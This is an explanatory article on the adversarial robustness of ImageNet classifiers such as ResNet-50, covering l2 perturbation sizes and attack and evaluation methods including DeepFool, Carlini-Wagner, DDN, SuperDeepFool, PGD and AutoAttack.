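# Adversarial robustness of ImageNet classifiers: why standard deep networks fail under small l2 perturbations

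## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For images, the attacker takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and adds a faint pattern of pixel changes, called a perturbation. The model then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence, while a person notices nothing wrong with the photograph. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) includes an example in which a network classifies a lightly perturbed image of a curly-coated retriever as a microwave. Standard models (networks trained only on unmodified images, with no added defence) have this weakness even when they do very well on ordinary photographs.

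### The dataset and the classifier

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million web photographs sorted under English nouns. Most research uses a subset, ImageNet-1K, which comes from a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with exactly one of 1000 labels. Paid workers voted on whether a photograph showed the labelled object, and when the organisers rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. The labels include 120 breeds of dog, so a wrong label on ImageNet may name an unrelated object or just a similar breed.

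The usual classifier is ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Very deep networks had been hard to train before this design. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, He and colleagues found that a plain 56-layer network fitted its training data worse than a 20-layer one. Their remedy was the residual block, which computes y = F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F is a short stack of layers (three convolutions in ResNet-50). The layers therefore only have to learn a correction to x. ResNet-50 chains sixteen of these blocks, and a final layer turns the result into 1000 scores called logits, one per class. When He and colleagues tested it on ten crops of each validation image, it misclassified 22.85%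 of the images.

The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the model's label is the class with the largest probability. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. It does this by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can use nearly the same computation to find the gradient with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. This gradient is an array of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the image, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign of each number shows whether the attacker should increase or decrease that value to raise the loss.

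### How the weakness came to light

People fooled learned classifiers for years before anyone tried it on deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, used gradients to build an attack. It lowers the classifier's score for "malicious" step by step, and whenever a step takes the input beyond the allowed distance from the original, it moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region. They used it to make a linear classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7 and to get malicious PDF files past linear detectors, usually by adding only five to ten keywords to the file.

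Neural networks seemed more robust in the PDF experiment because the attack stalled where the gradient was close to zero. This can happen far from the boundary between the two classes, where a network's score can be almost flat. The attack started working again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones. So a failed attack may be evidence of a weak attack rather than a robust model.

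Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same thing in deep networks for photographs and gave adversarial examples their name. For every sample they tried, they found a barely visible perturbation that made the network misclassify it, although a network that generalises well would be expected to ignore a change too small to alter what the picture shows. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled a set of perturbed photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, or about 1.7 steps on the 255-step brightness scale used in image files.

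Whether a perturbation causes errors depends on its direction as well as its size. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, one of their networks misread every image after tailored changes of about 0.058 per pixel, but random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Images perturbed to fool one network also sometimes fooled others. Digits perturbed for one small network gave a 20% error rate on a second network, which made no errors on the clean versions, while those perturbed for the second gave a rate under 7% on the first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a lasting description of the perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case".

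### The rules of the attack

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the standard definition. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example at radius ε is an image x + δ such that the norm of δ is at most ε and f(x + δ) is not y. The norm is a rule for measuring the size of the perturbation δ, and ε is the budget. Calling a model "robust" means very little without stating both the norm and the budget, because the definition depends on them.

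A budget of ε also permits δ = 0, so images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation count as successes for the attacker. Robust accuracy (the share of images that stay correctly classified under attack) therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy (the share classified correctly without an attack).

An attacker can either fix the maximum size of the perturbation δ and increase the loss as much as possible, or look for the smallest δ that changes the label. If size is measured with the Euclidean norm, the length of that smallest δ is the image's minimum l2 distance. Nobody knows how to compute this distance exactly for a large network in reasonable time. A successful attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, but a smaller one may exist. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound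 on robustness. A weak attack gives a loose bound, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The untargeted attack is never harder, and on ImageNet it may be much easier because many of the classes are similar breeds of dog. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on every other class, keeping the result closest to the original image.

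Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute any gradient, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can still succeed by training a substitute model on those outputs and attacking the substitute, since the resulting examples may also fool the original. Biggio and colleagues attacked their PDF detectors this way with a substitute trained on only 100 files, and evaded them nearly as often as with full knowledge. Research on why networks are fragile mostly assumes white-box access because it is closest to the worst case.

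### From norms to grey levels

The l2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A small perturbation raises the loss by roughly the sum of each change multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that when the l-infinity norm is limited to ε, the attacker does best to change every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. When the l2 norm is limited instead, the best first step is proportional to the gradient, so most of the change goes where the model is most sensitive and some parts of the picture hardly change.

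An l2 norm is easier to interpret as a change per input value. A ResNet-50 input has d = 150,528 values, and the square root of d is about 388. A perturbation of norm ε therefore has a root-mean-square change of ε/388 per value, or 255 × ε/388 grey levels. If the perturbation is spread evenly, every value changes by this amount. A norm of 0.5 is 0.33 of a grey level per value, and a norm of 3 is about 2 grey levels. Conversely, a change of 4/255 in every value, a common l-infinity budget on ImageNet, has an l2 norm of about 6.1.

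| l2 norm | Grey levels per value, 224 × 224 image | Grey levels per value, 32 × 32 image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| 6.1 | 4.0 | 28 |

A third of a grey level is less than an ordinary image file can record, because such files store only whole levels. An attacker can still use up a budget of 0.5 by changing about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, another ImageNet network, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves no value by more than one level. The perturbation that changed the retriever's label to microwave had norm 0.7. This was also about a third of a level per value, because Inception v3 takes slightly larger images, 299 pixels on a side.

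The last column of the table is a warning that the same l2 norm is not an equivalent budget on different datasets. Rony and colleagues test their CIFAR-10 models at a norm of 0.5, which ImageNet papers also use. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the same norm, spread evenly, allows seven times as much change in each value as it does on ImageNet. To match that change on ImageNet, the attacker would need a budget of 3.5. Even that isn't obviously the fair comparison, since the larger image also has 49 times as many values to change. Resizing has a similar effect. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to ImageNet size turns each original pixel into many, which moves the classes further apart as measured in pixels. If every pixel becomes a 7 by 7 block of copies, all l2 distances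 between images grow sevenfold.

### What the l2 norm is good for

The l2 norm is a poor model of real attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep a change indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling one. Spammers make their images from scratch. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

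The l2 norm is also a poor model of human eyesight. A perturbation with a norm of 3 could change the whole picture by 2 grey levels, which few people would spot, or brighten a 20 by 20 pixel square by 22 levels, which would be plain to see in a clear sky. A change with a much larger norm can also be hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would barely notice. If the picture contains a single sharp edge between black and white, running from top to bottom, the shift flips 224 pixels, or 672 colour values, and its l2 norm is about 26.

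These objections weaken claims of safety much more than demonstrations of failure. A model that withstands every perturbation up to some l2 budget may still misclassify an image that has been shifted or has a sticker in it, and Gilmer and colleagues report that defences built for one norm tend to fail against other kinds of attack. But they also grant that a small enough perturbation is indistinguishable from no change. An l2 budget of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 photograph is too small to change which object a person sees. If the model changes its answer within that budget, it is wrong, despite the norm's faults as a model of human vision.

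The small ball around a photograph also makes testing easier. Every image in it is given the photograph's label, so researchers can score a model on inputs that nobody has labelled by hand. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the set-up as an easily evaluated toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. But *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, still describes robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as "largely unsolved".

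Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, concede that the l2 norm "may not seem particularly realistic" as a threat, but defend it as the basic case, which can be studied both in theory and by experiment. The norm also has a simple geometric meaning. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. The smallest l2 perturbation runs straight from the image to the nearest border of its region and meets that border at a right angle. Its length is the ordinary straight-line distance between the image and the closest place where the model would change its answer.

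## How attacks find the smallest l2 change, and how small it is

To measure the minimum l2 distance of an image x that a network labels y, an attack has to make ‖δ‖ as small as possible while changing the network's label for x + δ and keeping every colour value of x + δ between 0 and 1. Changing the label is the hard part, because the label stays constant until it flips, which leaves no gradient to follow, and the boundary where it flips is a curved surface in 150,528 dimensions. Attacks therefore use the logits or the loss, which change smoothly, and differ mainly in how they keep the norm small.

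### The distance to a flat border

If the border were flat, a formula would give the answer. Pick one rival class k and call the difference between the two logits the gap, g(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x). The gap is positive while the network prefers y to k, and it is zero on the border between them. Suppose the gap is a linear function of the image, so that a perturbation changes it by w·δ, where w is the gap's gradient. To reach the border, the attacker needs w·δ = −g(x). Among all perturbations of a given length, the one pointing directly against w lowers the gap most, by ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap therefore has length

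‖δ‖ = g(x) / ‖w‖,

the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient. The perturbation itself is δ = −g(x) w / ‖w‖².

With a gap of 4 and a gradient norm of 40, the distance is 4/40 = 0.1, or about 0.07 of a grey level per value on a ResNet-50 input. A gap of 4 is not a close call, since it makes y about 55 times as probable as k. The network can be confident and fragile at once because its confidence depends only on the gap, while the distance also depends on how steeply the gap falls. (Why trained networks have such large gradients is the subject of the next section but one.)

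### DeepFool: repeating the flat-border step

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turns the formula into an attack on networks, which are roughly linear close to any one image. It computes the gap and its gradient at the current image, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of g. The steps tend to end on the border, so the attack finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

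At each step, DeepFool selects one of the 999 other ImageNet classes to move towards. In a linear classifier, the region with label y is a polyhedron. Each face is the boundary with one other class, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. DeepFool estimates the distance to each class by dividing the score gap by the gradient norm, then steps towards the nearest one. This need not be the class with the second-highest score. A runner-up that trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 20 is 0.15 away, while a class that trails by 4 with a gradient norm of 40 is 0.1 away.

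DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's l2 norm. That is about 0.4 for a photograph of mid-range brightness, which has a norm of roughly 200. The earlier fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, needed 4.7% to fool the same network on nine images out of ten. The comparison slightly favors DeepFool, because the sign method is suited to the l-infinity norm rather than l2.

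Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a crude attack can give a misleading measure of robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images made with the sign method and measured its robustness during training. Measurements with DeepFool showed that robustness fell after the first pass through the data. Measurements with the sign method did not show this fall and overstated the effect of the training.

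DeepFool is a greedy algorithm and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. It stops as soon as the image is misclassified, even if a smaller change to the original would produce a different wrong label.

### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty on size

The attack of Carlini and Wagner does not stop when the label changes. It goes on shortening the perturbation. It can also aim for a chosen label t, which the original DeepFool cannot. It minimises a sum of two terms,

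‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( largest logit other than z_t − z_t, 0 ).

As long as some class scores higher than t, f is positive, and lowering it moves the image towards t. Once t has the highest score, f is zero and the optimiser reduces only the norm, which moves the image back towards the original until another class's score nearly matches t's. For an untargeted attack, f becomes the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. To keep colour values valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises v.

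Szegedy and colleagues had used the same kind of sum with cross-entropy in place of f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST digits, and cross-entropy gave perturbations about a quarter longer than the logit gap did. Their explanation is that the target's logit rises almost linearly on the straight line from the image to the adversarial example, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one of the poorer versions, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. A constant c large enough to move the image from its starting point is then far too large near the adversarial example, and the optimiser does little to reduce the norm.

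Using logits also defeated defensive distillation, which had stopped DeepFool. This defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The logits are then about 100 times larger than usual, so the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and its gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Attacks that relied on this gradient failed, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance to the easiest wrong label was 0.36 with the defence and 0.17 without it, so distillation had moved the decision borders a little but had mostly removed the gradients that attacks used to find them.

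The attack's weak point is that the constant c must be tuned for each image. If c is too small, the optimisation barely changes the image, and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the image ends up well past the decision boundary. The attack therefore runs the optimisation several times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Rony and colleagues found that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST digits. They needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card, trying nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps for each.

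### DDN: letting the label set the length

The attack that Rony and colleagues proposed instead, called decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no penalty and so no constant to search for. It keeps a current length ε, which starts at 1, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, rescale it to a set step length, and add it to the perturbation.
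2. If the current image already has a wrong label, reduce ε by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to length ε, and clip any colour value that has left the valid range.

DDN uses the gradient only to set the direction of the perturbation and the predicted label only to set its length. Because DDN rescales the gradient, it doesn't matter that cross-entropy is almost flat around a confidently classified image. The step length falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, so the direction stabilizes.

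Near the border, the image's predicted label alternates between right and wrong, so ε alternately falls and rises. One increase and one decrease together multiply ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks. At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that worked. The 5% step was chosen because 100 reductions in a row would take ε from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one grey level in one value. A run of 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images took under ten minutes.

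A later attack, FMN (fast minimum-norm), carries the same idea over to other norms.

### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

The shortest perturbation must end on the border and meet it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 networks often do neither. Many went past the border, since they still fooled the network when scaled down to about 90% of their length. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the border's normal (the direction at right angles to the border) should be 1, but it was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, and 0.14 for an 18-layer ResNet, which is an angle of 82 degrees.

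DeepFool can miss the smallest change because it computes each step from the current point, without accounting for the distance from the original image. When the border is curved, several steps that are each locally the shortest can add up to a larger change than necessary.

SuperDeepFool adds one operation. It runs DeepFool until it reaches a misclassified image x̃, and computes the border's normal there as w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

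δ ← ( (x̃ − x)·w / ‖w‖² ) w.

If the border were a flat surface through x̃, the projected perturbation would be the shortest path to it from x. Projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the border's normal, so a perturbation of norm 0.3 at 60 degrees to the normal becomes one of norm 0.15 along it. Since the real border curves, the shortened perturbation may no longer reach it. If it doesn't, DeepFool runs again from the new point and the result is projected again. The attack stops when a projected image is misclassified, usually within five or six rounds, and a search along the final line then removes any excess length. The user doesn't have to choose a penalty constant or number of steps.

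Repeated projections with no DeepFool steps between them can shrink the perturbation towards zero, so adding more projections does not always help. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had a median l2 norm of 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with three projections reduced this to 0.14, while running DeepFool to completion before each single projection reduced it to 0.10.

DeepFool's wrong direction seems to enlarge its perturbations more than the excess length along that direction does. On a wide 28-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, trimming the excess length reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without any trimming. SuperDeepFool's direction is still imperfect, with average cosines of 0.80 on that network and 0.72 on the 18-layer ResNet, so its perturbations are probably not the shortest possible.

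### How small the distances are on ImageNet

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all of these attacks, plus two more, on a standard ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one (trained on perturbed images). FAB (fast adaptive boundary) uses flat approximations of the border, as DeepFool does, but is designed to stay close to the original image. ALMA (augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks) is a penalty method that adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs. The median norm in the table is the perturbation size at which an attack has changed the label of half the images.

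| Attack | Standard ResNet-50: median l2 | Gradients per image | Adversarially trained ResNet-50: median l2 | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

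Every attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of images. For half of the images, a perturbation of l2 norm 0.09 or less is enough to change the standard network's prediction. A norm of 0.09 corresponds to an average change of 0.06 grey levels per input value.

SuperDeepFool has the lowest figure in both columns, but its inventors ran the test, and ALMA, FMN and FAB come within 0.01 of it on the standard network. Its clearer advantage is speed, as it needs 37 gradient computations per image. More computation does not guarantee smaller perturbations, since the Carlini-Wagner attack used over 2,000 times as many gradients and found perturbations more than twice as large.

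The adversarially trained network comes from a public software library called robustness. The paper's appendix describes it only as l2 adversarially trained and gives no training budget, so the 0.80 can't be attributed to training at a particular ε. The table also shows that the choice of attack affects comparisons between networks. Adversarial training made the median distance 4.4 times as large when measured with DeepFool, and about nine times as large when measured with SuperDeepFool, the stronger attack.

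Rony and colleagues earlier measured distances for Inception v3, using 1,000 validation images it classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they tried to make the network assign each image each of 100 randomly chosen wrong labels. The last column below gives the average distance to the label that was hardest to reach for each image. The targeted Carlini-Wagner figures are the ones Carlini and Wagner published for their own sample of 1,000 images.

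| Attack on Inception v3 | Untargeted: mean l2 | Untargeted: median l2 | Random target: mean l2 | Hardest target: mean l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.38 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.71 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 1.22 |

In DDN's longer run, forcing a particular label takes 2.3 times the l2 distance needed to cause any wrong label, and forcing the hardest of 100 target labels takes 3.4 times. Spread over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, even the change for the hardest target is only about 0.6 of a grey level per value. An attacker can generally get a photograph of a dog classified as a particular piece of furniture with a change that nobody would see.

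DeepFool's median here is lower than DDN's, but its mean is no better and it failed on 1.5% of the images. One likely reason for the lower median is that DDN's images contained only whole grey levels, which matters a good deal when the perturbations are this small.

### Upper bounds, and how tight they are

All of these distances are upper bounds. For the standard ResNet-50, the bound on the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09 as attacks improved, while the network stayed the same.

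The measured distances also depend on how an attack is implemented and run. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool and reported a mean of 0.91 on Inception v3, while Rony and colleagues used a public library's version and got 0.38. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Rony and colleagues got the larger mean, 0.47 compared with 0.32 in the original paper. But Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 target classes for each image and kept the closest result, while Rony and colleagues ran a single untargeted attack.

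*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. To compare them on equal terms, it allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 validation images, a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

Since nobody knows the true minimum distances, they pooled the attacks by taking the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. They then plotted accuracy against perturbation size for the pool and for each attack. A stronger attack's curve drops at smaller perturbations. An attack's score is the area above its curve as a percentage of the area above the pool's curve, so an attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image.

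DDN ranked first among l2 attacks on ImageNet, ahead of another attack that scored 98.1%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so running several and keeping the smallest perturbation gives a tighter bound than using only one. SuperDeepFool was not among the 20 attacks compared.

DDN's first place is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 table, where its median is almost twice that of FMN. Rounding may partly explain the discrepancy. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, one library's ordinary DDN scored 82.4%, while a version labelled DDN-NQ, presumably for "no quantisation", scored 98%. If Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran DDN with rounding, they compared it with attacks that could change pixels by fractions of a grey level. The two papers also summarise their results differently, since the *AttackBench* ranking averages over four networks, three of them adversarially trained.

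Cinà and colleagues confirmed that implementations of the same attack can differ greatly. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 96% in one library and 65% in another, and FMN scored 98% in its original implementation and 66% in a library version. DeepFool scored 67% at best, consistent with its poor results on ResNet-50. A reported distance therefore depends on the implementation and its settings as much as on the algorithm.

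Four attacks of fairly different design, ALMA, FMN, FAB and SuperDeepFool, all find a median l2 distance of 0.09 or 0.10 for ResNet-50, which suggests that the true median is not far below. But all four follow gradients, so they could all miss the same nearby decision boundary. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the claim that standard networks are fragile, because a better attack can only make the distances smaller.

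### What survives in an image file

Most of these attacks treat colour values as continuous. Saving their results in an ordinary image file rounds each value to a whole grey level, which discards any change smaller than half a level. A perturbation of norm 0.09 spread evenly over a ResNet-50 input would change each value by 0.06 of a level, so rounding would erase all of it.

Real perturbations are uneven, so a few values may change by more than half a grey level. A norm of 0.09 is 0.09 × 255 ≈ 23 in grey levels, so the squared changes add up to about 527. A change of half a level contributes 0.25 to this sum, so at most about 2,100 of the 150,528 values, or 1.4%, can change by that much, and rounding removes the smaller changes. An attacker who wants a storable perturbation of norm 0.09 can change only about 527 values by one level each.

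Because their perturbations were much smaller than earlier ones, Carlini and Wagner noticed that rounding pixel values could undo an attack. When the sign method changes each value by a tenth of the full brightness range, rounding hardly affects the success rate. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem first and then rounded the result. If rounding undid the attack, they adjusted one value at a time until the image fooled the network again, which worked every time. Their success rates count only images that still fool the network after rounding and any adjustment.

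In each iteration, DDN rescales and clips the perturbed image, then rounds every value to one of the 256 levels before the network classifies it. The length ε therefore shrinks only when the network misclassifies an image that can be stored in a file, and the attack returns only such images. Its median of 0.32 on Inception v3 is an upper bound on the median smallest change for storable images. A perturbation of that length can change at most about 6,600 of the 268,203 values, or 2.5%, by one level each.

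Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clip SuperDeepFool's images to the valid range, but clipping leaves fractional pixel levels. Their figure of 0.09 is a sound measure of the distance to the decision boundary in the continuous space where the network computes. It does not show that an attacker could save a photograph with a change that small and still fool the network. Showing that would require an attack that rounds pixel values to whole levels. If the attacker can supply only the original photograph, the test would also have to include resizing and cropping. The Inception v3 experiments perturbed the image after it had been resized and cropped to 299 by 299.

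## Accuracy when the attacker has a fixed l2 budget

A tester can fix a budget ε and let the attacker look for any error within it, instead of measuring the distance to the nearest error. The allowed images fill a ball of radius ε around the photograph, and the test measures the model's robust accuracy at ε.

An image counts towards accuracy at budget ε if the network labels it correctly and its minimum l2 distance is greater than ε. The minimum distances therefore determine a curve of accuracy against ε, which starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) prefer minimum-norm attacks such as their FMN partly because one run gives the accuracy at every budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 ImageNet classifiers,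 gets its curves from a binary search for the smallest budget at which each image is misclassified.

Most papers report accuracy at a single l2 budget, which takes less compute than testing several and makes models easy to rank. But the ranking can depend on the budget, because one model may be more accurate at a small budget and another at a larger one.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss. With g for the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ, one step of the l2 version is

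xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η g / ‖g‖ ).

Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step the same length η, however flat or steep the loss is. P then projects the image back into the ball of radius ε around the original photograph. It leaves the total perturbation δ from that photograph unchanged if ‖δ‖ is at most ε, and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖. With a budget of 0.5, for example, a perturbation of norm 0.6 is multiplied by 5/6 and keeps its direction. The attack then clips any colour value below 0 or above 1. Clipping moves these values closer to those of the original photograph, so the image stays in the ball.

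A common rule sets η to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. For ε = 0.5 and 20 steps, each step has length 0.0625. If the gradient kept pointing the same way, the image would reach the surface of the ball after eight steps, and the other twelve would move it along the surface toward higher loss. PGD does not minimize the length of the perturbation.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two faults in this procedure. The first is the fixed step length. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps did not give better final results. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence of a strong attack.

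The second fault is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over all i other than y.

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0, and the gradient can vanish, as it did under defensive distillation. Croce and Hein showed this on a defended CIFAR-10 model attacked with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. Almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack much stronger.

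### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that use the same settings for every model. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step length automatically. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. At set points in the run, it halves the step length and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

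1. **APGD on cross-entropy** is the ordinary test with better step lengths. It was the strongest of the four methods against defences that use randomness.
2. **APGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** copes with inflated logits. In its simplest form, this loss is minus the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 2 it is −4/8 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if the network multiplies all its logits by 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
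3. **FAB**, the minimum-norm attack, also tries nine target classes. It uses gradients of the logits and looks for the nearest border, so it can succeed where raising a loss fails.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, judging only by the network's output scores, for up to 5,000 tries. It catches models whose gradients are useless.

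AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three defended models under each attack, alongside the accuracy their designers reported.

| Model and budget | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, l2, ε = 3 | 35.09 | 31.5 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 46.6 | 28.3 |
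| CIFAR-10 defence, l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 defence, l-infinity, ε = 0.031 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

In the second row, attacks using the DLR loss reveal a complete failure that attacks using cross-entropy miss. In the third, FAB fooled the network on none of the images it had classified correctly, and random search did better than every gradient-based attack. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported.

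The stronger attack accounts for only part of the fall in ImageNet accuracy under attack from 35.09% to 28.3%. Croce and Hein used 1,000 validation images, on which the network's clean accuracy was 55.3%, whereas its designers reported 57.9%. On those 1,000 images, switching from cross-entropy to the targeted DLR loss lowered accuracy under attack by 3.2 points.

Measured robust accuracy, like a measured distance, is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might find errors that the others missed. This includes accuracy measured with AutoAttack, which was proposed only as a minimum test. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, lists a CIFAR-100 model with an l-infinity robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under a further attack.

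### How masked gradients hid weak defences

In the late 2010s, much of the field mistook failed attacks for robustness. When a network masks its gradients, they no longer show an attacker how to change the image, but changes as small as before can still produce a wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had set.

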